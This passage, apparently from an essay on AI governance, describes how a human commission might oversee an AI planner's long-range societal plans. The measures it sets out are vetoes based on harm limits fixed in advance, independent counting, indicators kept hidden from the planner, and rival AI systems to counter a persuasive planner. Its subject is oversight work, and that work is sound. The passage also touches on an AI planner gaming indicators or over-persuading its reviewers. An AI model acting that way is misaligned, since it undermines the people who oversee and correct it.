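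Quantilizers and Laidlaw's method both protect people by keeping the planner near things people have tried. Laidlaw's theorem gives no guarantee about situations the trusted policy never leads to, so the method can't certify a country where people live for 300 years. Reviewers can mostly picture a plan that stays close to present policies, so they would rely less on indicators to judge it. But they give up any plan whose benefits depend on being very different from those policies.

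### Vetoes, questions and arguments

A review body that adopted the parts of these remedies that hold up would veto a plan only over counts of severe harm that have floors. It would set the limits before seeing any plan, because members who had already read a forecast of 300-year lives might relax a limit to get them. People independent of the planner would do the counting. The body would reject any plan forecast to break a limit, and would stop a plan already under way if it broke one.

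The commission could use its scorecard to decide what to ask about a plan, but not as grounds for approving it. When members see the income forecast, for example, they should ask which goods are growing and who receives them. The commission could use indicators withheld from the planner in the same way, investigating a bad result without telling the planner which figure caused concern.

Members would have to argue in words about the rest, including how people would spend their days, who could remove the government and whose approval should count if the plan changes what people want. Anyone voting for the plan would publish reasons that made sense without the scorecard. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, people gave numbers too much weight only when the competing attribute had no number, so members could first read the forecasts in words, beside equally detailed descriptions of family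 life and politics. Relying on words is also risky, since the planner may be very persuasive. The body would therefore need people, and perhaps rival AI systems, to argue against the plan.

Many thirty-year plans would fail at this stage because nobody could describe year 30 well enough to argue about it. Members might still be able to argue about the first five years. They could approve those alone and set a date for the next vote, as long as people could still undo those years' changes.
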